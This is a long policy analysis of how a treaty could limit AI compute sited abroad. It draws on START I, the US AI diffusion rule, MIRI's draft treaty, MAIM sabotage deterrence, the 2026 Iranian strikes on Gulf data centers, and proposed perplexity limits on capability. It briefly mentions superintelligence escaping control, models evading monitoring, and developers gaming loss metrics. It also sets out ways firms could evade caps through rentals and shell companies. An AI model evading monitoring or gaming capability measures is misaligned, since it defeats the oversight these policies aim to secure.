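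Placing a compute cluster closer to a rival has almost no benefit. Light travels through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers per second, so a signal sent along a straight cable would take about 55 milliseconds to reach Beijing from Virginia and about 30 from Abu Dhabi. Moving the cluster to the Gulf would save about 25 milliseconds, while a model often takes several seconds to generate an answer. Distance to a rival doesn't matter for training, because training produces a file that can be copied and run elsewhere.

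Proximity could matter more in a war. The undersea cables that connect Gulf data centers to Africa and Asia run through the Red Sea and the Strait of Hormuz. *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes both routes as vulnerable. If the cables failed, a cluster in the region could keep serving armed forces there. But inference for a military headquarters needs far fewer chips than a large training run, so a limit on big clusters would probably not prevent such use.

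Being close to a rival also makes a cluster easier to attack. Iranian drones can reach Abu Dhabi but not Virginia.

### Counting

The commentary does give reasons for START I's other rules on location. The parties confined deployed silos to listed bases "to facilitate silo accountability", and they restricted mobile launchers because movement made the number deployed hard to verify. Each restricted area could hold at most ten road-mobile launchers, and its garages and other fixed structures could not have room for more launchers than the party had declared. The launchers could leave for training within a deployment area of up to 125,000 square kilometers, about one and a half times the size of the UAE, but the garages still showed how many belonged there.

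A data center's power supply could play the same role. At the ratio in Humain's expansion plans, a site with a 100-megawatt connection can run about 32,000 chips, regardless of how many its owner declares. Substations and cooling equipment are also hard to hide. Hendrycks and Khoja argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that the data centers used for the most advanced AI are so large and give off so much heat that builders can't easily put them underground. Emirati officials plan to bury some facilities, which will test that claim.

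Each party to START I could open its own bases to the other's inspectors, but neither could offer access to a third country's land. This is a reason to keep compute at known sites that inspectors can enter, whether at home or abroad. If the UAE agreed to admit inspectors, they could count the chips at a campus in Abu Dhabi as easily as at one in Texas.

Violations of a ban on siting compute abroad would also be less obvious than violations of a ban on basing missiles abroad. An ICBM silo in Canada in 1991 would clearly have been American. A large data center in Malaysia could belong to a Malaysian company with Malaysian customers, so its existence would not prove a violation.

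Rented capacity is even harder to track. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that the largest cloud companies do not publish lists of their clients or of where they place each client's work, which can move between regions. Counting the chips in a building would still work, but it would not show which country's firms were using them.

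A renter could also stay below the size that satellites can reliably detect. A firm that rented 500 chips in each of 40 data centers would have 20,000 chips, but its share of each site would use only about 1.6 megawatts, below the detection threshold of about 10 megawatts. This would be awkward for training a large model but would work well for inference.

Even an accurate count of chips might not show how far a rival has advanced. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that compute, chips and data centers are an imperfect guide to progress. Launcher counts had a similar weakness because they didn't measure the missiles' accuracy or readiness. But a better training method can change what the same chips produce much more than maintenance can change a missile.

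### Circumvention

If a cap covers only what is on a party's own territory, the party can meet it by moving the excess to another country. Compute is easier to move than launchers. A firm can start renting compute abroad by signing a contract, whereas satellites can detect a new silo being dug.

The war in the Gulf gave some idea of how quickly computing work can move. After Iranian drones damaged Amazon's data centers there in March 2026, the company advised customers to move to other regions. By September, most customers had re-established their operations elsewhere, using backups or data they could still reach (Haranas 2026, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). Much of this was ordinary business computing. A developer that suddenly needed 50,000 advanced chips in another country would have more trouble, because spare capacity on that scale is scarce.

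Firms will move if the incentive is strong enough, as Chinese developers did when American export controls kept the best chips out of China. A treaty that capped compute only inside China and the United States would give firms from both countries the same incentive.

However, the parties have alternatives to banning compute abroad. The treaty could count all the compute that a party's firms own or rent, as SALT II counted launchers abroad, provided the home state could find out about it. The parties could also limit the supply of chips, but that would do little about the chips already in third states and would need the cooperation of Taiwan and other suppliers.

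The treaty might also allow some compute in third states. The Soviet Union accepted American missile sales to Britain partly because the British force was small. The finished Stargate UAE cluster might be acceptable for the same reason, but the whole planned campus would be five times as large, and a rival would have much more reason to object.

### Custody

A host state controls the land under a building and can send police inside, but this gave hosts limited power over missiles. Ukraine, for example, could not easily have used the missiles on its soil after 1991, because Moscow held the launch codes.

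AI chips would normally work for whoever seized them, unless the manufacturer had built in a lock. Model weights are more exposed, because a host's intelligence service could copy them and leave the original in place, so the owner might never find out. The host could then run the model on other chips, outside any limit the treaty placed on the original cluster. A rival government would also have reason to worry, since one more state would have the model.

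Bringing the weights home would not make them safe, though. Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most AI labs as "remarkably lax" and think well-resourced states could obtain the labs' information. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* likewise treats weight theft as one way China could keep up with the United States. Hosting the weights abroad gives one more government physical access to them, which matters most when the other defenses are good.

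Owners can also protect themselves by keeping their most capable models off foreign sites. A host that seized chips would get only one generation of hardware that would be outdated within a few years, and it would probably lose its supply of new chips. The UAE has particular reason to be careful because the American approvals for G42 and Core42 are temporary.

The host country may have its own custody problem. CSIS states that Amazon's infrastructure was processing targeting data for American military operations while it also served Gulf banks and public services, and that Washington had not meaningfully consulted Gulf governments. The commentary gives no evidence for the claim about targeting data. Countries that hosted American missiles knew what the missiles were for, but Gulf governments would have found it hard to check how the infrastructure was being used, because in a commercial cloud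 the provider controls the machines and the customer controls the work.

### The attacks on Gulf data centers

American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on 28 February 2026. Iran retaliated with drones and missiles against the Gulf states (Tuoi Tre News, *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes*, 2026). Before dawn on 1 March, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the UAE. A third, in Bahrain, was damaged by a strike nearby.

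After Iranian drones struck its data centers, AWS reported structural damage, power loss and water damage from firefighting (Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026)). In the UAE, AWS divides its data centers into three "availability zones", kept separate so that a failure in one does not stop the others. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the attack knocked out two of the three, and cites the Uptime Institute's description of it as the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider. The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services* reports that about 60 services were disrupted. Banking and payments were among the activities affected.

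In September AWS announced that it could not recover data held only in one of the Emirati zones. Its Bahrain region was effectively offline, with damage across several zones. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, reported permanent losses of customer data in both countries. The damage in Bahrain seems too extensive to have come from a single explosion near one building. Statement's *Middle East* mentions a direct Iranian hit there in early April, which would help explain the damage but needs confirmation.

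Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC) claimed responsibility and cited Amazon's support for the American military. It also told state media that the attacks were meant to identify what role the facilities played in supporting enemy forces. RUSI thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether the United States or Israel was using these buildings for military work. Iran could still harm the Gulf economies and American technology companies without knowing this.

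Iran later published a list of 29 technology targets in Bahrain, the UAE, Qatar and Israel. On 3 April an IRGC officer released a video that threatened the Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi with "complete and utter annihilation". The threat was conditional on American attacks on Iranian civilian infrastructure, according to TNW's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI’s $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026). The OECD's *Iran Threatens Destruction of Stargate AI Data Center in Abu Dhabi* (2026) recorded no attack on the campus as of 6 April. A ceasefire was in effect by 9 April, according to Small Wars Journal's *Iran’s Stargate Threat* (2026).

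It is less clear that hosting American data centers brought the war to the Gulf. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* attributes the targeting to military use of the sites and to the Gulf states' choice of American over Chinese partners for their AI projects. A CSIS commentary reports that Iran hit the UAE, which had aligned itself most openly with the United States and Israel, harder than more cautious neighbors such as Qatar, but also that Iranian strikes stopped gas production at Qatar's Ras Laffan complex. Iran also hit ports and cities, and it would probably have attacked the Gulf states even if they had hosted no data centers.

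The data centers added targets that were expensive and easy to hit. A person quoted in Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026) asked who would insure a $20 billion facility that a $5,000 drone could take out. A data center is closer to a warehouse with a large power supply than to a hardened concrete missile silo. But an enemy has to destroy a missile before someone fires it, perhaps within minutes. An attacker has less reason to hurry with a data center, so the danger to its host in a crisis is less immediate.

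Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans*, argues that Iran failed to frighten investors away. Events have mostly supported him so far, since work on the main Gulf projects has continued and Washington loosened its export rules for the UAE in July. But continued investment does not answer the entanglement argument, which concerns the safety of people who live near a target. Unlike investors, they can't protect themselves by moving their money or buying insurance.

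### Threats to sabotage AI projects

Iran attacked cloud data centers during a war that was not about AI. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect governments to threaten data centers because of the AI inside them. Their paper *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction, in which each nuclear power refrains from attacking because the other could retaliate.

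The argument concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks. A state that alone possessed it might be able to dominate every other state, or might lose control of it and endanger everyone. Its rivals could not rely on promises of good behavior, so they would try to stop the project first. They could begin with spying and covert sabotage, move on to cyberattacks, and in the extreme case bomb the data centers. Each government would expect this and so avoid the most threatening projects. Hendrycks and his coauthors want to make the standoff safer through agreed steps of escalation, more openness about data centers, and sites far from cities.

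*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that governments could end up in such a standoff by default. Whether it would last is disputed.

One problem is that nobody can say exactly what would trigger an attack. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a missile launch is plainly visible. Hendrycks and Khoja propose fully automated AI research as a red line, and argue that a somewhat vague threat can still deter. They expect such research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to act. MIRI, a research institute that favors halting the development of superintelligence, doubts in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that outsiders could detect soon enough that research had become fully automated, because AI systems take it over gradually.

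MIRI also expects sabotage to delay a project without stopping it. Developers save copies of a model during training and can go back to an earlier one. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. AI hardware is also spread over many operators.

Hendrycks and Khoja quote a simpler objection from researchers at RAND, an American policy institute. A government that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that threats would still force the government to spend money on protection and would reveal its intentions if it carried on. That is reasonable, but it makes MAIM sound more like a way to slow a rival down than to deter one.

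The threats could also start a war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that MAIM works only if the key decision-makers already believe in it, and that someone may always fail to get the message. Delaney estimates the odds of each step, with China as the saboteur. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60 percent chance that it would then attack AI projects seriously enough to delay them by six months, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would then back down. The chance of all three is about 25 percent.

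### When the target is in a third state

In his estimate, Delaney assumes the data centers are in the United States. One of his main reasons for doubting that China would attack is that strikes on American soil could bring fierce retaliation. A strike on an American company's cluster in Abu Dhabi might bring less retaliation, so China's threat to attack would be more credible and the attack easier to order. The size of the difference would depend on whether the United States had promised to defend the UAE and whether Americans died. Iran's strikes are weak evidence of this, because Iran was already at war with the United States.

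Attacking a foreign site would also achieve less, because a developer with most of its compute at home could carry on without it, as MIRI's objection about scattered hardware would suggest. To stop the project, a rival would have to attack the home sites as well, and would then face the retaliation it had hoped to avoid.

When compute is in a third state, a rival can put pressure on the host government, which it could not do if the compute were in its user's home country. The Emirati government could cut the power to a cluster, and might prefer that to a missile strike. This could make sabotage less violent. But the host would need to know which user was causing alarm. An American threat against Tencent's planned cluster in Indonesia, for example, would put Indonesian territory and probably British property at risk because of what a Chinese company was doing.

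Destroying a data center would also harm its other customers. Building far from cities, as *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends, protects people from the explosion but not from the loss of services. Stargate UAE is in the desert, but if Emirati government agencies come to depend on it, destroying it could disrupt much of the country's administration. RUSI explains that a data center with both military and civilian users can be a lawful target, but only if the expected military benefit outweighs the harm to civilians. An attacker that doesn't know who the users are cannot properly weigh the two.

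Iran's threat against Stargate differed from MAIM in its purpose. The IRGC wanted to discourage the United States from bombing power plants and other civilian infrastructure in Iran, and did not object to any model that OpenAI might train at the campus. It could have threatened any valuable American property in the Gulf, but a famous AI project was an obvious choice. A host therefore runs some risk even if the cluster on its soil does nothing that a rival considers dangerous.

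A ban on siting large clusters abroad would spare third states that risk. It would also mean that the only targets for a government determined to stop an American or Chinese AI project would be on the territory of a nuclear power.

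## How different location limits would treat offshore compute

A treaty could ban large clusters abroad, much as START I banned foreign bases for strategic launchers. It could also limit each country's total compute, including compute abroad, cap the compute in each host country, or allow clusters only at declared sites under monitoring. The same data center could be legal under one of these rules and illegal under another, especially if the firm using the chips rents them.

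A hypothetical firm makes the rules easier to compare. It uses 1,000,000 chips, measured in H100-equivalents, with 600,000 in its home state, 250,000 in allied states and 150,000 in one Gulf state. It rents 100,000 of the Gulf chips from a local company and owns the other 900,000.

| Design | What it counts | Who answers for the chips | Closest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on clusters abroad | Clusters outside national territory | The firm's home state | START I |
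| National total | All compute of a state's firms, wherever it is | The firm's home state | SALT II |
| Host cap | Compute in each foreign country | The host country or the chips' owner | US diffusion rule, 2025 |
| Declared sites | Every cluster above a small size | The state where the site is | MIRI's draft treaty, 2025 |

### A ban on clusters abroad

A ban would affect this firm the most. The firm would have to shut down or bring home 400,000 chips, which make up 40 percent of its compute. These include chips in allied states, since START I treated an ally's territory as abroad. Bringing all 400,000 home would require roughly 400 megawatts of new domestic power capacity, based on Koopmanschap and Barten's ratio of power to chips.

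If the ban covered only chips the firm owned, the firm could keep the 100,000 it rents abroad. It could also sell the 300,000 it owns there to local companies and rent them back, which would let it comply without shutting any down.

Even a ban that covered rentals would not limit the firm's total compute. The firm could rebuild all 400,000 chips at home and have as much as before. START I combined its basing ban with ceilings on launchers and warheads, and a compute treaty would probably need a ceiling on compute too.

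Harithas (2025), in an analysis published by CSIS, argues that demand for compute is growing too fast for the United States to confine AI infrastructure to its own soil. This objection is weaker against a treaty whose parties have already agreed to limit compute, but stronger against a rule that excludes sites in allied countries, where inspectors could probably work almost as easily as at home. The same analysis also contains an argument for a ban. Each new foreign site creates another route for diverting chips to China, and companies choose sites for cheap power and financial incentives, which may lead them to countries Washington cannot rely on.

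If the Gulf state stayed outside the treaty, its own companies could still buy chips and train models unless the parties also banned transfers.

### One national total

Under a national total, the firm would add 1,000,000 chips to its home state's count if the treaty attributed compute to the user, or 900,000 if it attributed compute to the owner. Moving chips between countries would change neither figure, so firms would have no reason to go abroad to avoid the cap.

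A serious weakness of the owner rule is that it would count the 100,000 rented chips against the Gulf state, so no party would be responsible for them if that state had not joined the treaty. The firm could also sell its other 50,000 Gulf chips to its landlord and rent them back, which would cut its own count to 850,000. It could do the same at home. If a Gulf company bought the 600,000 chips in the home state and leased them back, a pure owner rule would leave them uncounted even though they were on a party's own soil.

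A pure user rule has the opposite problem. It would stop counting the firm's foreign chips if the firm rented them to customers from non-parties, even though the firm could take them back when the contracts ended.

A safer rule would count all compute on a state's territory toward that state's limit, along with everything its firms own or rent elsewhere. Some chips would then count more than once, for example if a Chinese company rented chips located in Indonesia from an American company. The parties could accept this, since it would only tighten the limits slightly, or they could count such chips only toward the limit of the user's state.

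Rentals also vary over the year. If the firm rented its 100,000 chips for only three months, its average over the year would be 25,000, but its peak would still be 100,000. A cap on the average would let a firm use its whole year's allowance on one large training run.

A cap on the national total would do little about the dangers of foreign sites. The firm could move all 1,000,000 chips to the Gulf without breaking the cap, leaving them within reach of the host's police and of Iranian drones.

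### Caps for each host country

The United States set detailed host caps in its AI diffusion rule of January 2025, an export regulation. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, the rule sorted countries into three tiers. The first contained the United States and 18 allies, and the third contained China, Russia, Iran and other countries that Washington distrusted. All others, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia, were in the middle tier. Each middle-tier country had a quota of 790 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip power, which was enough for about 50,000 advanced chips rated roughly the same as an H100.

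Companies from the United States and the 18 allies could apply for a trusted status with separate limits. Under the text published by BIS, a trusted company could place at most 7 percent of its AI computing power in any one country outside the first tier, and at most 25 percent in all such countries together. A trusted American company could place at most 50 percent outside the United States. Only chips owned by the company, its parents or its subsidiaries counted toward these percentages.

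If the example firm were American and had this status, the limits would apply as follows.

| Limit | Share if rented chips count | Share if only owned chips count |
|---|---|---|
| 7% in one middle-tier country | 15%: broken | 5.6%: met |
| 25% in all middle-tier countries | 15%: met | 5.6%: met |
| 50% outside the United States | 40%: met | 33.3%: met |

The firm therefore complied with the rule as written, because its 50,000 Gulf chips were only 5.6 percent of the 900,000 it owned. If rented chips had counted, it would have had to move 80,000 chips home or to allied states. If it had ended rentals instead, it would have had to give up about 86,000, because the total used to calculate the share would also have shrunk.

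The rule still covered rented chips, but it did not count them against the renter. BIS acknowledges in its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* that a data center's owner, its security provider, the owner of its chips and the user of those chips may all be different companies. It told the chips' owner to apply for trusted status. Without that status, the chips the owner received under license counted against the host country's quota.

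The landlord's 100,000 chips were twice the basic quota of 50,000. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says a country could double its quota by signing an agreement with Washington on export controls, clean energy and technology security, in which case this one landlord would have used the whole quota. But a Gulf company in a country with such an agreement could also apply for national trusted status, which allowed up to 320,000 chips over two years outside the country's quota.

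A Gulf state could therefore have hosted far more compute than the headline figure of 50,000. If it had an agreement, one local company had national status, and the example firm used its full 7 percent there, the total could have reached 483,000.

The caps also left several ways around them. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips needed no license and did not count against the quota, so 59 separate buyers could together have brought in 100,000. The firm could have met the 7 percent limit, even if rentals counted, by putting 70,000 chips in each of two Gulf countries and 10,000 in a third. It could also have put all 150,000 in one Gulf state if it had grown at home until it owned 2.2 million chips in total, because the limit applied to each country's share of its compute and not to the amount.

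The rule was much stricter about advanced training. Trusted companies could not train the most powerful closed models, "in whole or in part", outside the first tier without permission. They could run finished models outside it, and could fine-tune them (train them further) with up to 25 percent of the operations used for the original training. Depending on how BIS classified reinforcement learning, the fine-tuning exception might have let a company do much of its later training in the Gulf.

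BIS also required trusted companies to report the chips at each of their facilities every February and August, and to give 60 days' notice before moving chips between the countries covered by their special status. This was more demanding than START I's notice rule for bombers abroad.

Nobody tested any of this in practice. Companies had until mid-May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, and the Commerce Department dropped it that month. *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws, lists the rule as defunct. But CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*, a copy of the regulations, still included the rule's percentages in August 2026.

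Washington has since relied more on approving particular buyers. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai describes a shift toward a global licensing system centered on Washington, in which a country's ability to train its own frontier models may depend on White House approval. Under the July 2026 rule for the UAE, the example firm and its landlord could import as many chips as they could buy if both were on the approved list.

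Host caps in a treaty would need a different basis from the US quotas. The United States could impose quotas on countries that had never agreed to them because it controlled the supply of chips. It also required trusted companies to end their dependence on advanced chips from Chinese firms. China would be very unlikely to accept that requirement in an agreement with the United States. The United States and China would have to agree on a quota for the UAE that covered everyone's chips, and probably persuade the UAE to accept it.

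### Declared and monitored sites

Under the MIRI draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a cluster could be in any participating country. The parties would ban concentrations of more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. They would require approval and monitoring for training runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, and ban larger ones.

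The limit on cluster size supports the limits on training. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at a precision commonly used for training, and a training run might achieve half of that. At this rate, 16 chips would reach 10²² operations in about two weeks but would need four years to reach 10²⁴. The example firm's 100,000 rented chips could reach 10²⁴ in under six hours.

If the Gulf state joined the agreement, the firm could keep all its chips where they were, and their ownership would not matter. It could run existing models on them but could no longer train large new ones. If the Gulf state stayed out, 150,000 chips would be in unmonitored facilities, and the firm's home state would presumably have to make it withdraw. The landlord could keep its 100,000 chips and look for other customers.

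The draft is much tougher on non-parties than START I was. The parties would control exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to them, and could then impose sanctions or disrupt a dangerous project in other ways. MIRI thinks that if the US halted alone, the halt might last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. An agreement between the US and China might last perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up, and a Gulf state with hundreds of thousands of chips would be an obvious candidate to do so.

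MIRI expects most states to join, partly because members could access AI infrastructure for permitted uses. But a Gulf government that wants to become an AI power may be reluctant to join, because it would have to admit inspectors under an agreement whose executive council would initially include only the United States and China.

A firm could try to evade the size limit by splitting 100,000 chips into 6,250 clusters of 16, but it would have trouble buying and connecting them unnoticed, especially because the parties would track new chips from the factory and search for existing ones. An open violation could be much faster. If the Gulf government expelled the inspectors and seized the 150,000 chips, it could perform 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the draft's limit, in about 15 days. MIRI acknowledges that leaving chips in existence could make such a breakout quick, but wants to preserve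 the safe use of current AI.

### When a rental should count

Both the ban and the host cap need a rule for rentals, because treating every rented chip as a foreign base would cover even a student who rents one for an afternoon. START I's 30-day test for bombers would be far too lenient. A firm that rented 100,000 chips and ran them at half speed could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 23 days, then copy the model home and let the contract end.

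A size test alone would also fail if it applied to each site or contract separately. If the threshold were 10,000 chips, a firm could avoid it by renting 5,000 in each of 20 countries.

The parties could combine size and time by counting H100-days, where one H100-day is the use of one H100-equivalent for one day. A run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 2.3 million H100-days. If the parties feared runs of that size, they could count a firm's rentals once it had used 2 million H100-days abroad within twelve months. They could also count all of its rentals immediately if it had more than 10,000 H100-equivalents abroad at once, so that the firm could not finish a run on a very large rental before anyone noticed. Both thresholds would have to apply to the firm's total across all its rental contracts and all foreign countries.

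The table tries this rule on six cases.

| Rental | H100-days | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A university rents 64 chips for three weeks | 1,344 | Does not count |
| The example firm rents 100,000 chips for 24 days | 2.4 million | Counts from the first day |
| The firm splits the same rental across 20 countries | 2.4 million | Counts from the first day |
| A developer rents 8,000 chips for a year on 25-day contracts | 2.9 million | Counts from day 250 |
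| An online shop rents 15,000 chips for a six-day sale | 90,000 | Counts from the first day, though harmless |
| Eleven shell companies each rent 9,000 chips for 24 days | 216,000 each | Does not count, though together they could perform 10²⁶ operations |

The rule handles split rentals and repeated short contracts well. It would count the example firm's 100,000 rented chips, which would put the firm over a 7 percent host cap. The online shop is a minor problem that the parties could probably solve by exempting short rentals that use only a small part of the annual allowance.

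The shell companies are a more serious problem. The parties could add up the companies' rentals only if they knew the companies were working together, and the unclear links between Alibaba, Speedmatrix and Megaspeed suggest how hard that might be to prove. A rule based on the model being trained would help. The diffusion rule's phrase "in whole or in part" covered a training job even if only a small share of it ran abroad, no matter how many companies held the contracts. Inspectors would still need evidence that the pieces belonged to the same job.

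Splitting a job across countries also makes it technically harder. Ordinary large-scale training would run slowly across 20 distant sites, but reinforcement learning is easier to divide because each site can produce and score its own attempts and send back only the results. A threshold that applied to each site separately would therefore miss much of this work.

MIRI cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. To keep pace, the threshold of 2 million H100-days would have to fall to about 25,000 after four years, or fewer than 70 H100s running for a year. Many ordinary businesses would then exceed it. MIRI proposes restricting research on better training methods partly for this reason.

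### Controls on where models go

A government can also control where companies put their models, and China is moving toward doing so. The Jerusalem Post reported that rules in force since July 2026 require authorization to export restricted Chinese technologies, services and related data. According to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*, officials also asked industry whether to stop foreign manufacturers such as TSMC from making advanced chips designed by Chinese companies.

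In October 2026 China published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne reported that the controls would cover deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreign users' access to a model through a website, an app or a programming interface. The draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers.

If the example firm were Chinese and its model were restricted, it would need a license to install the model on any of its 400,000 chips abroad, whether it owned or rented them. It could serve the same foreign customers from its 600,000 chips at home without a license.

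The draft would not limit compute, however. If a Chinese company trained a model from scratch in Malaysia, the weights would be created there, not exported from China. To restrict such training, Beijing would have to control the code, data or expertise that the company's engineers took with them, and the final list may or may not do that.

The American diffusion rule had a similar provision. In a middle-tier country, a trusted company could store the weights of its most advanced closed models only at a facility that a company from the first tier owned or operated. The example firm could have stored the weights with its own 50,000 chips in the Gulf, but not with the 100,000 it rented if the landlord both owned and ran the building.

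### Limits on capability

Some recent proposals would apply regardless of location. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

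OpenAI's suggested measure is perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. For each word or word fragment, testers look at the probability the model gave to what actually came next. They average the negative logarithms of these probabilities to get the "loss", and perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A perplexity of 8 means the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Lower scores are better, so a limit would prohibit models from scoring below a set value.

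Under such a limit, the example firm would have to stop at the same point whether it trained in Texas, Abu Dhabi or both, and it would gain nothing by selling its chips and renting them back.

In the week before Altman and Brockman's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on perplexity. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed shared measures but objected that pretraining loss does not reflect the reinforcement learning that comes afterward. For example, two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of overall capability, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica 2026). GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, according to a Chinese news report, *Anthropic回应AI限速设想*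 (凤凰网科技 2026), so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

Kaplan also argued that developers could easily make the loss look worse without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never produced the letter Z could still be very capable, but it would assign zero probability to any text containing that letter, so its perplexity would be infinite. Auditors would easily notice this trick, but they might miss subtler ones.

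Despite these problems, Larsen and colleagues think a perplexity limit would help if a reasonable third party judged compliance. Constantin notes that OpenAI did not say where to set the first limit, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. According to 凤凰网科技, Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. Together, these measures would be harder to game than loss alone.

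Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a "speed limit" that also does not depend on where the chips are. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

Capability limits work only for models that someone can test. If a company secretly trained a model on rented chips in the Gulf, its declared models could all pass while the hidden one exceeded the limit. Counting chips would at least give other governments a reason to ask what the cluster was doing. Larsen and colleagues also warn that developers would keep discovering better training methods that the limit kept them from using. If those methods leaked, a developer outside the agreement could use them on chips in a country that had also not joined.

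Kaplan also objects that a limit on pretraining loss would push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of models that behave in ways people did not intend. Developers can spread much of that work over many sites, so a loss limit could make small rented clusters abroad more useful to them, which are the ones a location limit is most likely to miss.

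## Which state has jurisdiction over a foreign-sited cluster

A treaty limit on compute abroad achieves little unless some government can make firms obey it and must answer to the other treaty parties if they don't. Several governments may each have part of the power to enforce the limit on a foreign cluster.

### Rules, enforcement and responsibility

A state can make rules for a cluster in another country only if it has a connection to the cluster that international law recognizes. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), Richardson, Yi and colleagues describe the two main ones. Under the territorial principle, a state can regulate conduct that occurs or has substantial effects in its territory. Under the nationality principle, it can regulate its own citizens and companies even when they act abroad. Several states can have valid claims over the same cluster.

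The power to enforce those rules is narrower. In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission. Congress could forbid American firms to train large models in Abu Dhabi, but FBI agents could not enter a data center there to stop a training run. The US government would have to act against the firms' money and managers in the United States.

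Responsibility under a treaty is separate from both powers. A treaty could make the United States responsible for a training run in Abu Dhabi that no American official knew about. If the UAE had not signed, it would have no obligations to the treaty's parties, even if its police were at the site.

Missile negotiators rarely had to work out which state was responsible for a launcher, because international law treats the acts of a state's armed forces as the state's own. The United States and the Soviet Union argued about whether the submarines at Holy Loch were based there, but not about whose they were. The main exception was the breakup of the Soviet Union, which the Lisbon Protocol dealt with.

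International law does not normally treat a private company's acts as those of its government unless the government directs or controls them. If a firm rents 50,000 chips abroad, its home state has not broken a promise about its own conduct. To cover such rentals, a treaty has to count the firm's compute or require the state to control its firms. Companies such as G42, which the UAE's national security adviser controls, are harder to classify. A rival state could argue that G42 acts for the UAE, but would probably need evidence of government instructions as well as ownership.

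A treaty could connect a cluster to a state through its location, its owner, its operator, its user or the origin of its chips.

### Territory

The host state has the strongest means of enforcement, since it can send in police, cut the power or withdraw a permit. The Chemical Weapons Convention relies heavily on this by requiring each party to prohibit everyone on its territory, including foreign companies, from doing what the convention forbids.

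Applied to compute, this test clearly places each building under one state's jurisdiction. It would also place much of the world's compute under the United States government. Richardson and colleagues cite an estimate that 54 percent of worldwide capacity is in the United States.

The test fails when the host state has not joined the treaty, and it works poorly when the host does not know what its data centers are running.

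### The owner's headquarters

International law usually assigns a company to the country where it is incorporated, rather than the country where it has its headquarters. In the *Barcelona Traction* case of 1970, the International Court of Justice treated a company as Canadian because it was incorporated and had its registered office in Canada, although most of its shareholders were reportedly Belgian. By that standard, a subsidiary that Microsoft set up in the UAE would be Emirati.

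American export rules instead trace a company to its ultimate parent, so they reach Chinese companies in Malaysia. A rule in the Federal Register (2026) sets a presumption of denial for some chip exports to such companies. The rule on chips going to Malaysia and four other countries, in force since November 19, 2026, uses the same test to favor American companies. It exempts recipients with an American headquarters or ultimate parent if the exporter files reports.

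Those rules govern who may receive chips. A home state that was responsible for its companies' clusters would need to restrict the companies themselves. American investment controls are a closer model for such restrictions. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026), a proposed rule, would require American persons to report certain deals with foreign companies working on sensitive technologies, and would prohibit others. Because the duty falls on the American investor, the U.S. government does not have to claim power over the foreign company. A party to a compute treaty could similarly bar its own companies from owning large clusters abroad.

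However, ownership is easy to change, as G42's talks about a sale to American companies show. The owner may also be a lender or landlord with no say over how the chips are used.

### The operator

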